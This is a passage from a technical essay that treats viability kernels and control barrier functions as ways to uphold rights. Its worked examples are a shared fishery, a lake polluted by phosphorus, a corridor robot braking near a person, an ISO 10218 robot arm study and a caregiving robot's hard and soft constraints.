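The floor of 50 does not affect where the kernel begins. If future users accepted a floor of 20, the kernel would still begin at 60, because only a stock of at least 60 can supply 10 tonnes a year indefinitely. The lower floor would only delay the breach, from the fourth year to the twelfth for a stock of 55. The conflict here is mostly between people who fish now and people who fish later, rather than between fishing and conservation.

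The kernel also determines how much freedom present users have. To keep next year's stock at 60 tonnes or more, they can take at most $x - 50$ tonnes. With a stock of 75 tonnes they may take anything from 10 to 25 tonnes, but with a stock of 60 they must take exactly 10.

### Removing the states that cannot last

A line of algebra was enough to find the edge of this kernel. The general procedure starts with all the permitted states and removes every state from which every permitted input leads out. Some of the remaining states may have depended on the ones just removed, so the procedure has to be repeated on the smaller set until nothing changes. In the notation of Ocaña Anaya and colleagues, where $f(x,u)$ is the next state,

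$$V_0 = \{x : (x,u) \in D \text{ for some } u\},$$

$$V_{k+1} = \{x \in V_k : (x,u) \in D \text{ and } f(x,u) \in V_k \text{ for some } u\}.$$

The set $V_k$ contains the states from which the system can stay permitted for at least $k$ more steps.

We can run this by hand if we count the fish in whole tonnes, round each year's growth down, and assume that the water holds at most 200 tonnes. We need to test only a harvest of 10 tonnes, since a larger one leaves fewer fish.

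| Round | Stocks removed | Next year's stock after a harvest of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 51 | 48, 49 |
| 2 | 52, 53 | 50, 51 |
| 3 | 54 | 52 |
| 4 | 55 | 54 |
| 5 | 56 | 55 |
| 6 | 57 | 56 |
| 7 | 58 | 57 |
| 8 | 59 | 58 |
| 9 | none | – |

A stock of 60 leads back to 60, so no round removes it. Each round before the last removes at least one state, so the procedure always ends when there are finitely many states. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) notes that the number of steps is at most the number of states. Here, nine rounds were enough for 151 permitted stocks.

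If the stock can be any real number, the procedure never ends. After $k$ rounds the set begins at

$$60 - \frac{10}{1.2^k},$$

which is 51.7 after one round, 53.1 after two and 58.4 after ten. It gets as close to 60 as anyone likes without arriving. Each $V_k$ contains the kernel, so an engineer who stops early has a set that is slightly too large, and for protecting a right that is the wrong direction to err in. A stock of 59 would pass the test after ten rounds and still lead to a breach.

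One can also approach the kernel from inside, by guessing a set and checking that it is controlled invariant. One such guess is all stocks of 65 or more. A harvest of 10 from a stock of 65 leaves 66 for next year, and larger stocks leave more, so the set is controlled invariant. Users who rely on this set lose only the freedom to let the stock fall to between 60 and 65.

Sometimes a single round is enough. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues proved this for a fishery with two interacting species and separate fishing fleets, under mild assumptions about how fishing slows growth. If each species at least replaces itself when both are at their minimum stocks and the fleets take their minimum catches, then $V_1$ is already the kernel. The shared stock doesn't meet this condition, because 50 tonnes with a harvest of 10 grow back only to 48. If present users were owed 8 tonnes instead, the stock would grow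 back to 50.4, and every stock of at least 50 tonnes would be viable.

### Why the cost explodes

For states that vary continuously, the usual method is an algorithm that Patrick Saint-Pierre published in 1994. It covers the states with a grid and removes grid points instead of states. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) point out in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management* that this works only if the states are bounded. They therefore replace a quantity $x$ that can grow without limit with $x/(x + x_{\text{mid}})$, which stays below one. The constant $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the value around which the grid should be most accurate.

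A grid with 100 points for each variable has $100^n$ points for $n$ variables. The corridor has two variables, so its grid has 10,000 points, which a computer can check quickly. If the robot is instead in an open hall with one walking person, its position, heading and speed take four variables and the person's position and velocity take another four, so the grid has $10^{16}$ points. A computer that checks a billion points a second needs almost four months for one round, even if it tries only one input at each point. A second person multiplies the number of points by 100 million.

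Choosing better variables greatly reduces the computation time. If there are no walls nearby, only the person's position and velocity relative to the robot matter, which removes three of the eight variables and shortens the round to ten seconds. But computation time still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and rights tend to add more of them. A consent flag only doubles the grid, but a promise with a deadline requires adding a clock as another variable.

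### A duty before anyone is wronged

Suppose the stock is at 60 and this year's users take 15 tonnes, leaving 54 for next year. They got their harvest, the next users can get theirs too, and the stock is above its floor. Four years after the large harvest, however, the stock is at 49.6, below its floor. An inspector who looks only for breaches will have to blame the people fishing just before this one, even though they took 10 tonnes a year, the least they were entitled to. They had no permitted alternative, whereas the users who took 15 tonnes could have taken less.

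Anyone with a duty to keep a system within a permitted set therefore also has a duty not to let it leave the kernel while they can prevent it. For example, someone who accepts an obligation to keep the stock at 50 cannot consistently think they are free to take a harvest that would make this impossible. This second duty exists only because of the claims and would lapse if their holders waived them.

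On Hohfeld's scheme, this duty would have to match somebody's claim, but no claim has been broken in the year of the large harvest. The users who take 15 tonnes plausibly owe the duty to the people whose claim they put beyond saving, but wrong them only when the breach comes. This is more plausible than saying that they wrong future users at once by removing the assurance that their claim will be met. If an unexpectedly good year restored the stock, future users would have lost nothing they had a claim to. Similarly, someone who drives home drunk and meets nobody has breached a duty, yet no pedestrian can complain of an injury.

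A fisherman might object that this duty takes fish from him because of a violation that only a model predicts. He has a point, because the kernel depends on the growth rate. If fish that remain in the water grow by 30 per cent a year instead of 20, a harvest of 10 is sustainable from a stock of about 43, so a stock of 55 is safe. A regulator who assumes 20 per cent would then be denying him fish that no future user has a competing claim to. This is a reason to treat the growth rate as uncertain, as a later section does, but not to wait for the stock to fall to 49.6.

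How bad it is to leave the kernel depends on whether the system can return. Kittel and colleagues classify states on this basis. From some acceptable states, the system cannot avoid entering undesirable states for a time, but it can then reach a region where it can remain. The stock at 55 is an example, because one lean year with a harvest of 5 brings it back to 60. From other acceptable states, which they call sunny abysses, the system can be in the desirable region only finitely many more times. The corridor robot at 1 m and 2 m/s is in such a state, because it cannot reverse.

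### The corridor's kernels

For the corridor, the kernel follows from the stopping distance, which is $v^2/4$ metres with the brakes fully on. If the person stands still, a state is viable exactly when that leaves half a metre:

$$d - \frac{v^2}{4} \ge 0.5.$$

One can check the edge by differentiating. With $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = u$, the left-hand side changes at the rate

$$-v - \frac{uv}{2} = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{2}\right).$$

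With full braking ($u = -2$), the rate is zero, and the robot moves along the edge of the kernel until it comes to rest. Weaker braking makes the rate negative while the robot is moving, so a robot on the edge leaves the kernel.

If the person may walk towards the robot at up to $w$ metres per second, the duty is the restated one: the robot must be at rest by the time the gap reaches half a metre. In the $v/2$ seconds that the robot needs to stop, the person can cover $wv/2$ metres. The condition for a moving robot becomes

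$$d - \frac{v^2}{4} - \frac{wv}{2} \ge 0.5.$$

States in which the robot is at rest also belong to this kernel, whatever the gap, since it can keep the duty by staying still. At $v = 2$ and $w = 1$, the robot needs 1 m to stop, the person covers 1 m in that time, and half a metre must remain, so the robot has to start braking at a gap of 2.5 m.

Solving for $v$ turns the kernel into a speed limit for each gap:

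$$v \le -w + \sqrt{w^2 + 4(d - 0.5)}.$$

| Gap | Top speed, person standing still | Top speed, person may approach at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 2.8 m/s | 2.0 m/s |

The assumption about walking matters a lot. Suppose the designer uses the limits for a standing person, the robot is 1.5 m away at 2 m/s, and the person starts walking towards it at 1 m/s. Even if the robot brakes fully at once, it hits them about 0.6 seconds later at 0.7 m/s. Guarding against a child who runs at 3 m/s would require a distance of 4.5 m, and the robot could then hardly move in many corridors.

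Control engineers often find the same set by *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. The engineer first scores every possible trajectory so that the score is positive exactly when the trajectory accomplishes the task. For the task of staying within a constraint, the score is the smallest value of the constraint function along the trajectory. The *value function* then gives the score from each starting state when the controller maximises it and any disturbance minimises it. The disturbance, in this case the walking person, may react to what the controller has done so far but not to what it will do next. For a person standing still in the corridor, the value is $d - v^2/4 - 0.5$. At 1 m and 2 m/s it is −0.5, so even the best braking ends half a metre too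 close. The sign of the value shows whether a state is viable, and its size shows by how much. In less simple cases the value function solves a partial differential equation, which a computer works through backwards from a final time. The usual numerical methods need a grid for this too, so the computation grows just as rapidly.

### A lake that farmers share with everyone else

In both examples so far, everyone agreed on how the system behaves. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, studied a lake whose users do not. Fertiliser washes phosphorus into the water. Too much of it makes the lake eutrophic, which harms wildlife and drives away residents and tourists. The state consists of the inflow of phosphorus $L$ and its concentration in the lake $P$, with

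$$\dot L = u, \qquad \dot P = -bP + L + r\,\frac{P^q}{m^q + P^q}.$$

The term $bP$ is the phosphorus the lake loses through its outlet and to the sediment. The last term is the phosphorus that returns from the sediment, which is small while $P$ is low, rises steeply around $P = m$, and levels off at $r$. The input $u$ is the rate at which the inflow changes, and it is limited because farmers cannot change their methods quickly. These limits play the same role as the robot's brakes.

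The constraint set is $L \ge L_{\min}$ and $P \le P_{\max}$. Alvarez and colleagues write about desirable states, not rights, but the bounds are easy to read as claims: farmers may discharge enough phosphorus to keep farming, and the other users are entitled to clear water.

Their example lake has $b = 0.7$, $m = r = 1$ and $q = 8$, with a minimum inflow of 0.1 and a maximum concentration of 1.4. Suppose the farmers are already at their minimum and the concentration is 1.2. The lake then loses 0.84 per unit of time, and gains 0.1 from the farms and 0.81 from its own sediment. The concentration therefore rises by 0.07 per unit of time, and the farmers can't keep it from passing 1.4 without going below the agreed minimum. At a concentration of 1.0, the sediment returns only 0.5 and the lake recovers. The boundary between recovery and decline at this inflow is about 1.09, so in nearly a quarter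 of the permitted range, even the minimum inflow can't keep the concentration within the limit. In other states the concentration is low but the inflow is so high that even the fastest reduction allowed comes too late, as with a robot that is still some way off but moving too fast to stop in time.

Now suppose a mayor and a farmers' representative accept the same constraints but believe in different values of $b$ and $r$, so each has their own kernel. Alvarez and colleagues show that settling on the states in both kernels can fail, because the two may agree on where the lake should be and what to do today but disagree later. Take a state on the edge of the mayor's kernel and inside the farmers'. The mayor thinks that only the fastest possible reduction will work, and the farmers' representative can agree to it. But if the mayor is right about the lake, it then moves along the edge of the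 mayor's kernel until it leaves the farmers' kernel. From there, the farmers' representative expects a breach, whatever anyone does.

Their solution treats the disagreement as a disturbance. They let the disputed numbers take any value in a range that covers everyone's beliefs, and they compute the *guaranteed viability kernel*, the largest set of states in which one control rule can keep the lake whatever values in the range occur. They prove that every member can accept this set, because the lake stays in it whichever member is right, and each state in it has at least one action that is safe under every member's model. Members can keep their own models, but they must disclose them to a trusted third party and agree on which quantities to measure and which actions are admissible.

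Covering the full range of each parameter can make the test too cautious. Suppose one member believes in a loss rate of 2.1 and a recycling rate of 80, while another believes in 2.2 and 100. The range then includes a loss rate of 2.1 with a recycling rate of 100, which describes a lake that recovers more slowly than either of them thinks. The committee then has to guard against a combination that none of its members believes in. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel may therefore be smaller than it needs to be.

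They applied the method to Lake Bourget, the largest lake entirely within France, using real measurements but an imaginary committee of four. The farms could discharge at least 25 tonnes of phosphorus a year, a figure they chose somewhat arbitrarily, and the concentration had to stay below 24.76 micrograms per litre. One member used a different formula for the sediment, and two others were unsure about a parameter. The group's kernel was not empty, and it took about 16 minutes to compute on a grid with 1,000 points for each of the two state variables. When they tightened the limit to 15 micrograms, the kernel still contained some states. When they also let $m$ lie anywhere between 26 and 27, the kernel was empty, and the computation took about two hours. This means that no single rule keeps the lake clear for every version of it that the committee is willing to consider, though it may still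 be possible to keep the actual lake clear.

### Thresholds as rights of future generations

In economics, Martinet (2011), in *A characterization of sustainability with indicators*, interprets sustainability thresholds, such as a minimum level of consumption or of a natural resource, as minimal rights of all generations. An economy is sustainable if it satisfies every threshold at all times. A working paper, Martinet (2009), *Defining sustainability objectives*, contrasts this with the usual practice of adding up everyone's welfare over time. Unlike thresholds, a sum allows one generation's large gains to offset another's shortfall.

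Policymakers tend to choose thresholds one at a time. A ministry of fisheries sets a minimum catch, an environmental agency sets a minimum stock, and nobody checks whether both can be maintained indefinitely. If the water in the fishing example can support at most 55 tonnes, no stock is large enough to sustain a harvest of 10 tonnes a year. The kernel is then empty, and the two agencies have granted rights that cannot all be honoured. *How to Take Rights Seriously* (Long and Martinet, 2016) acknowledges this problem, noting that no possible action remains when floors are too high and ceilings too low.

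Martinet replies that one should find out what is achievable before declaring anything a right. Economists first determine, without making any value judgement, every combination of thresholds that the economy can satisfy for ever from its present state. Society then picks the combination it prefers. The kernel of the chosen thresholds cannot be empty, because it contains at least the present state.

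He works this out for a standard model of an economy that has capital $k_0$ and a stock $x_0$ of a resource, such as oil, that does not renew itself. Output is $k^\alpha r^\beta$, where $r$ is the rate of extraction and $\alpha > \beta$, and people consume or invest it. If they must leave an amount $\underline{x}$ of the resource in the ground, the highest consumption that they can guarantee to every generation is

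$$c^+ = (1-\beta)\,\big[(\alpha-\beta)(x_0 - \underline{x})\big]^{\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}}\; k_0^{\frac{\alpha-\beta}{1-\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, for example, preserving half of the resource lowers guaranteed consumption by 16 per cent, and preserving nine tenths lowers it by 44 per cent. If people preserve all of the resource, they can guarantee no consumption. The formula shows how much a right to an untouched resource would reduce a right to consume, but not which combination is fair.

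When there is only one threshold, we can also calculate how high it can be set. Economists use the term *maximin value* for the highest level that every generation can enjoy, and Doyen and Martinet (2012) show in *Maximin, viability and sustainability* that it can be found from viability kernels. In the fishery, the kernel for a minimum harvest of $u$ begins at a stock of $6u$. From a stock of 55, the highest harvest that users can guarantee for ever is therefore 55/6, or about 9.2 tonnes.

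Setting the threshold that high would be unwise. At 9.2 tonnes, the stock of 55 is exactly on the edge of the kernel, so every generation must take exactly that amount and a single bad year ruins the arrangement. De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues (2018), in *Ecosystem Viable Yields*, make this point about the highest catches a fishery can guarantee, which they call "crisis limits" and do not recommend as targets. They add that the minimum levels for different species have to be set together, because the species depend on one another. Before an El Niño, Peru customarily raises the minimum stock of anchovy without considering lower catches of other species.

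Long and Martinet add that thresholds reduce welfare even when they are achievable. They propose choosing thresholds by combining an index of rights with ordinary discounted welfare. If rights have enough weight, society chooses the strictest thresholds it can satisfy, and these determine the whole path of development. Society weighs rights against welfare only when it decides how much each generation is entitled to. Once it has decided, no amount of welfare justifies going below the threshold. This is a reply to anyone who thinks of rights as side constraints and finds it strange to weigh them against welfare at all.

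A more serious difficulty is that the achievable thresholds depend on where the economy starts. Suppose again that users take 15 tonnes from a stock of 60 and leave 54. If the next generation repeats Martinet's procedure, the highest harvest it can guarantee is 54/6, or 9 tonnes. The right to 10 tonnes has disappeared, and the new accounts show no violation. Martinet notes that his criterion is inconsistent over time and that later generations may revise the thresholds. He also finds that welfare can hold steady or even grow under such revisions. Revisions that raise the thresholds are largely unobjectionable. But a procedure that lets people reduce their successors' rights by using up what those rights depend on does not protect those successors. At a minimum, an earlier generation's thresholds should remain in force as long as there is any way to return to them.

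There usually is one, but it requires a sacrifice. With a stock of 55, users can guarantee every generation 9.2 tonnes. They could also take 5 tonnes this year, let the stock recover to 60, and leave every later generation 10. Martinet's criterion rules this out, because it does not allow the present generation to have less so that others can have more. Sen's view, that a right nobody can realise at present may still be a right if people could change the circumstances, points towards taking the smaller harvest this year. This year's users would give up almost half of their harvest so that every later generation could have an extra 0.8 tonnes. Over enough years the gain adds up to a great deal of fish, but none of it goes to the users who took less. If the previous generation overfished, it is hard to see why this one should bear the whole loss.

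## Enforcing the set while the system runs

A corridor robot inside the viability kernel can still respect the person's claim, but it can also drive out of the kernel. At a gap of 2.5 m and a speed of 2 m/s, it has a metre to spare, but its delivery-planning software may command it to accelerate until that margin is gone. The robot therefore has to check each command before it reaches the motors. The usual tool is a *control barrier function*, which converts the requirement to stay in the set into a limit on the input at every instant.

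### The barrier condition

Let $h$ be a smooth function of the state that is non-negative exactly on the set that the robot must not leave:

$$S = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

The value of $h$ works as a margin. As the system moves, the margin changes at the rate

$$\dot h = \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u),$$

where the gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast $h$ changes with each state variable. Nagumo's condition restricts this rate only at the edge of the set, where $h = 0$. As Derajić points out, a controller that followed it to the letter could approach the edge at full speed. A control barrier function extends the restriction to the whole set, so that the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if

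$$\max_{u \in U}\; \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x))$$

for every state $x$ in the region where the controller will operate. Here $\alpha$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with a constant gain $\gamma > 0$.

The definition requires only that some admissible input satisfy the inequality. The controller then has to pick such an input at each moment. If it does, and $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, then

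$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\gamma t} h\right) = e^{\gamma t}\left(\dot h + \gamma h\right) \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(t) \ge e^{-\gamma t}\, h(0).$$

A margin that starts positive therefore stays positive. With $\gamma = 1$, a margin of 1.25 m is still at least 0.46 m after one second and 0.06 m after three.

Ames and colleagues also report a converse. If some controller can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, and the gradient of $h$ is nonzero on its edge, then $h$ satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some $\alpha$. An engineer who requires the condition can therefore still enforce any set of this kind that another method could keep invariant.

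### What the theorem assumes

The controller computes $\dot h$ from a model, so the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the corridor robot is 1.5 m from the person and moving at 2 m/s, where it must brake fully, but a wet floor reduces its braking from 2 m/s² to 1.5 m/s². The robot then needs 1.33 m to stop and ends up 0.17 m from the person. The model also leaves out the delay between checks, during which a real robot keeps the same input.

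The gradient of $h$ must not be zero on the edge of the set. An engineer could cube the corridor margin to get $h = (d - 0.5 - v^2/4)^3$, which is non-negative on exactly the same states. But on the edge its rate of change is zero whatever the robot does, so even full acceleration satisfies the inequality there. Ames and colleagues note that the influential 2017 paper on barrier functions did not state this assumption, although its proof depends on it. The theorem also requires that a small change in the state changes the control input by a proportionately small amount.

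The robot must also have enough control authority. The maximum in the definition runs over $U$, the inputs that the machine can actually produce, and an engineer who ignores those limits can write a safety proof that does not hold for the real machine. For example, $h = d - 0.5 - v^2/40$ would be correct if the brakes were ten times as strong. At 1 m and 2 m/s this function equals 0.4, which wrongly indicates that the robot is safe. With $\gamma = 1$ the condition then requires braking at 16 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver, and the robot hits the person.

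If the condition also holds outside the set, it brings the system back after noise or a modelling error pushes it out. Outside the set $h$ is negative, so $-\alpha(h)$ is positive and the margin has to grow until the system returns. The theorem can keep a machine that cannot reverse, such as the corridor robot, from leaving the set, but it cannot bring the machine back. At 1 m and 2 m/s the robot's correct margin, $d - 0.5 - v^2/4$, is −0.5 m, and making it grow fast enough would take braking at 2.5 m/s², which is more than the robot can manage.

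### The filter

Most robots already have a controller that pursues the task. Engineers usually leave it alone and add a safety filter behind it. The filter takes the proposed input $u_{\text{plan}}$ and solves

$$\min_{u \in U}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|u - u_{\text{plan}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

For most machines, the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the input $u$. The constraint is therefore linear in $u$, and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve in well under a millisecond.

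This arrangement puts the duty before the task, so when the two conflict, the task gives way by as much as the duty requires, however important the delivery is. Under the penalty method of Batzorig and colleagues, a stronger command from the planner made the robot brake less. With the filter, by contrast, a robot moving at 2 m/s with a gap of 1.5 m brakes fully whatever the planner proposes. Ames and colleagues use the same ordering for cruise control, where the program may miss the driver's chosen speed but must keep the following distance.

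If the proposed input already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged, and the duty requires nothing more of the robot. This fits a side constraint well, but it doesn't make the robot courteous. If the planner keeps aiming at a point behind the person, the robot rolls up to the half-metre line, stops and waits, whereas a considerate porter would have pulled over much earlier. The filter applies the constraint only at the present instant and does not search for a way round.

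"The smallest change" also depends on how one measures change. For a robot that can both brake and steer, it depends on how much steering counts as equal to a given amount of braking, which the person's claim does not determine.

### The corridor filter

For a person standing still, the edge of the kernel supplies the barrier:

$$h = d - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{4}, \qquad \dot h = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{2}\right).$$

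With $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition $\dot h \ge -h$ becomes a limit on the acceleration:

$$u \le 2\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At $d = 2$ and $v = 1$, the margin is 1.25 m and the robot may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². If the planner proposes 2 m/s², the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s², but it leaves a proposal to coast unchanged. At $d = 1$ and $v = 1$, the margin is 0.25 m and the robot must brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. When $h = 0$, it must brake at its full 2 m/s².

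If the person may walk towards the robot at up to $w$ metres per second, the designer has to make the inequality hold for the worst thing that the person might do, which is to walk straight at the robot at full speed. Then

$$h = d - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{4} - \frac{wv}{2}, \qquad u \le 2\left(\frac{h}{v + w} - 1\right).$$

Here are both limits for a robot moving at 1 m/s:

| Gap | Limit on $u$, person standing still | Limit on $u$, person may approach at 1 m/s |
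|---|---|---|
| 3 m | none below the motor's own 2 m/s² | −0.25 m/s² |
| 2 m | +0.5 m/s² | −1.25 m/s² |
| 1.25 m | −1 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 1 m | −1.5 m/s² | too late |
| 0.75 m | −2 m/s² | too late |

At 2 m, the assumption about walking determines whether the system speeds up or brakes fairly hard, and the second filter brakes even if the person never moves.

The required braking also depends on the gain $\gamma$. At $d = 1$ and $v = 1$, the robot could coast for another quarter of a metre and still stop in time, so the person's claim does not yet require any braking. The robot must brake at 1.5 m/s² because the designer chose $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 4$, the required braking in this state is zero and the robot may coast. A low gain gives smoother stops and leaves room for errors, but it slows the task more than anyone's claim requires. The designer who sets the gain is deciding how far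 the robot goes beyond its duty, so the choice is not purely technical.

Both filters need an extra rule for a robot at rest. In the version for a standing person, $\dot h$ is zero when $v = 0$, whatever the input, so the filter sets no limit. A robot parked exactly half a metre away that checks its commands every tenth of a second could start moving, brake at the next check and stop 2 cm too close. In the version for an approaching person, a stopped robot at any gap below 1.5 m gets a negative limit, which it cannot meet because it cannot brake any further. The program then has no solution, even though the robot is behaving correctly.

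The remedy is to keep a stopped robot still until the second filter's limit becomes positive, which happens when the gap exceeds 1.5 m. Until then, the person can walk right up to it. This satisfies the restated duty, which requires that the gap be at least half a metre or the robot be at rest. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) lists similar functions, monitored standstill and a restart interlock, in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots.

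Roboticists call a closely related property *passive safety*, meaning that a collision happens only if a moving obstacle runs into the robot while the robot is stopped. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves this property for a broad class of controllers, but notes that a robot may still "go kamikaze" and stop where nobody can avoid hitting it. Suppose a porter pushes a heavy trolley at 1.5 m/s, takes half a second to react and can slow it at 1 m/s². He needs almost 1.9 m to stop. If a robot drives up and stops 1.5 m in front of him, he crashes into it, even though the robot satisfies the restated duty. The article also defines a stricter property, *passive friendly safety*, which requires the robot to stop far enough away for him to brake. That seems the better reading of what people are owed, but the designer must know how quickly they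 react and how well they brake.

### Leaving out the input

The mistake that beginners usually make is to use the claim itself as the barrier. With $h = d - 0.5$, the rate of change is

$$\dot h = -v,$$

which does not contain $u$. The condition becomes $v \le d - 0.5$, a statement about the present speed, and no choice of acceleration can make it true or false at that instant.

Suppose the robot is at 2 m and 1 m/s and the planner proposes full acceleration. The condition holds, since 1 is less than 1.5, so the filter changes nothing. About 0.16 seconds later the condition fails and the program has no solution. Many filters avoid this problem by allowing violations with a penalty. Here that makes matters worse, because no input reduces the violation, so the filter always selects the planner's own input. The robot crosses the half-metre line after about 0.8 seconds at 2.6 m/s, and the filter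 never changes a command.

The number of times one has to differentiate $h$ before the input appears is its *relative degree*. In the corridor the gap has relative degree two, because the input changes the speed and the speed changes the gap. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) gives the standard repair, a *higher-order* barrier. One treats the condition that the input cannot affect as a new set to keep, and differentiates again:

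$$h_1 = \dot h + \gamma_1 h = \gamma_1 (d - 0.5) - v, \qquad \dot h_1 + \gamma_2 h_1 \ge 0.$$

The second inequality contains the input and gives

$$u \le \gamma_1\gamma_2\,(d - 0.5) - (\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)\,v.$$

If the input appears only after further differentiation, the designer repeats the step. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) states the general theorem, which Xiao and Belta proved in 2019. The theorem guarantees invariance for the set of states where $h$, $h_1$ and any further functions before the last are all non-negative. As *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes, it does not guarantee invariance for the original set alone. In the corridor, the robot's starting speed must be at most $\gamma_1(d - 0.5)$. With a gap of 1 m and $\gamma_1 = 1$, the limit is 0.5 m/s, although a robot moving at 1.4 m/s could still stop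 in time.

A larger $\gamma_1$ allows higher speeds close to the person but requires harder braking. On the edge of the new set the robot has to brake at $\gamma_1 v$, and brakes of 2 m/s² can do this only at speeds up to $2/\gamma_1$. With $\gamma_1 = 1$, a robot at 3.5 m and 3 m/s would need to brake at 3 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s² would stop it with 0.75 m to spare, but the higher-order filter has no solution there. The engineer must therefore either add a speed limit or accept that the brakes cannot uphold the guarantee at higher speeds.

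The construction can also fail outright. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives a system in which the factor multiplying the input is zero whenever one state variable is zero, and no choice of the functions $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ fixes this.

The other repair is to build the barrier on the kernel, as the corridor filter does. Ames and colleagues describe a practical way to do this without needing the whole kernel. The engineer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines $h(x)$ as the smallest margin the system would reach if it started the manoeuvre now. Under mild conditions $h$ is then a control barrier function, because the manoeuvre is always an admissible way to satisfy the inequality. For full braking in the corridor, the smallest margin is $d - v^2/4 - 0.5$, which is the barrier above. A gentler manoeuvre that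 brakes at 1 m/s² gives $d - v^2/2 - 0.5$, which is still valid but excludes states the robot could safely use.

For more complicated machines, the value function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a natural candidate for a barrier function, since it is non-negative exactly on the kernel. Derajić cautions that the function can have kinks where its gradient does not exist, and that the argument that it satisfies the barrier condition covers only states inside the kernel. He also trains neural networks to approximate such functions, so that a robot can use them in places it has not seen before. The network learns only what non-negative amount to subtract from the measured distance to the obstacles, so even a badly trained network cannot mark a state as safe when the robot's measurements place it inside an obstacle. It can still get the braking distance wrong. Using a method that needs no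 grid, he handles systems with up to 13 state variables, whereas grids become impractical beyond five or six. The result is a barrier candidate that has been tested in simulation and on real robots but not proven to be valid.

### A safety standard written as a barrier

ISO 10218 allows people and robot arms to share a workspace in two main ways. Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard the robot may hit. Speed and separation monitoring prevents contact by slowing the robot down as people come closer. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, turned the second of these into a barrier:

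$$h = d_{\min} - C.$$

Here $C$ is the minimum distance, 0.25 m, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance there would be between the arm and the person if the arm began an emergency stop now. The prediction assumes that the arm keeps its speed for a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and then slows at 2.5 m/s², while the person keeps their present acceleration. This is the evasive-manoeuvre construction with a moving person added, and the controller applies it to each relevant pair of points on the person and the arm.

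The robot was a UR10e, an industrial arm, hung from the ceiling. A camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, a radar sensor double-checked the person's position, and the controller updated its commands 500 times a second. Parma and colleagues compared three controllers on the same pick-and-place task, with the same recording of human movement. The baseline could only slow the robot along its path, and it applied the usual speed limit, which assumes that a person is approaching at a constant 1.6 m/s. The second controller was a plain barrier filter of the kind described above. The third also used the barrier, but it could slow the task down smoothly and had to keep every joint within a "tube" around the planned path.

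| In 15,000 simulated seconds | Usual speed limit | Barrier filter | Barrier with slowing and tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 63% | 93% |
| Mean deviation from the path | none possible | 3.8 cm | 1.4 cm |

On the real arm the mean deviations were 2.3 cm for the plain filter and 1.1 cm for the third controller.

Part of the large increase from 41 laps to 789 comes from allowing for less movement by the person. With the study's settings, if a person is standing still 1 m from the arm, the usual rule lets the arm approach at just under 0.6 m/s. The new barrier stays non-negative up to about 1.6 m/s because it uses the person's current speed, which is zero. If the person suddenly steps forward, they rely on the quarter-metre margin and the controller's rapid updates for protection. In the corridor, the same change of assumption accounts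 for the difference between a limit of −1.25 and one of +0.5.

In a test on the real arm with a live person, $h$ sometimes became negative. When the person moved quickly towards the robot, the controller usually drove the arm away. In some intervals, though, the arm was still moving towards the person while $h$ was negative, because its motors could not reverse it fast enough. Parma and colleagues report this and suggest a larger $C$. Their conclusion that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety" is still too strong, because the theorem assumes enough control authority, which the arm lacked in those intervals.

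When the program has no solution, the controller sensibly brakes as hard as the motors allow and ignores the tube. In simulation, the solver also ran out of time in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second. When this happened, the arm repeated its previous command for one cycle.

This barrier uses the agent-neutral version of the duty, since $h$ falls whether the person or the arm closes the gap. A stopped arm can therefore still be in breach and have to retreat. Retreating requires free space, and the plain filter's evasive movements carried the arm into the operator's own workspace. A worker may well prefer an arm that stops to one that swings away in an unexpected direction, and the agent-relative wording of the corridor duty would permit stopping.

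### Hard and soft constraints in caregiving

A robot that feeds or washes someone has to come close to them and respect many of their smaller wishes. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents E²-CARE, a Cornell University system that divides its constraints into two classes. Hard constraints are fixed in advance, and the robot must never violate them. When the robot cuts with a knife, they include keeping 10 cm from any person, keeping its own links 5 cm apart and staying within its joint limits. A language model writes the soft constraints for each occasion from a description of the task, the person's preferences and the objects in the room. For example, if the robot is feeding someone who is watching television, it should move slowly and not block the screen.

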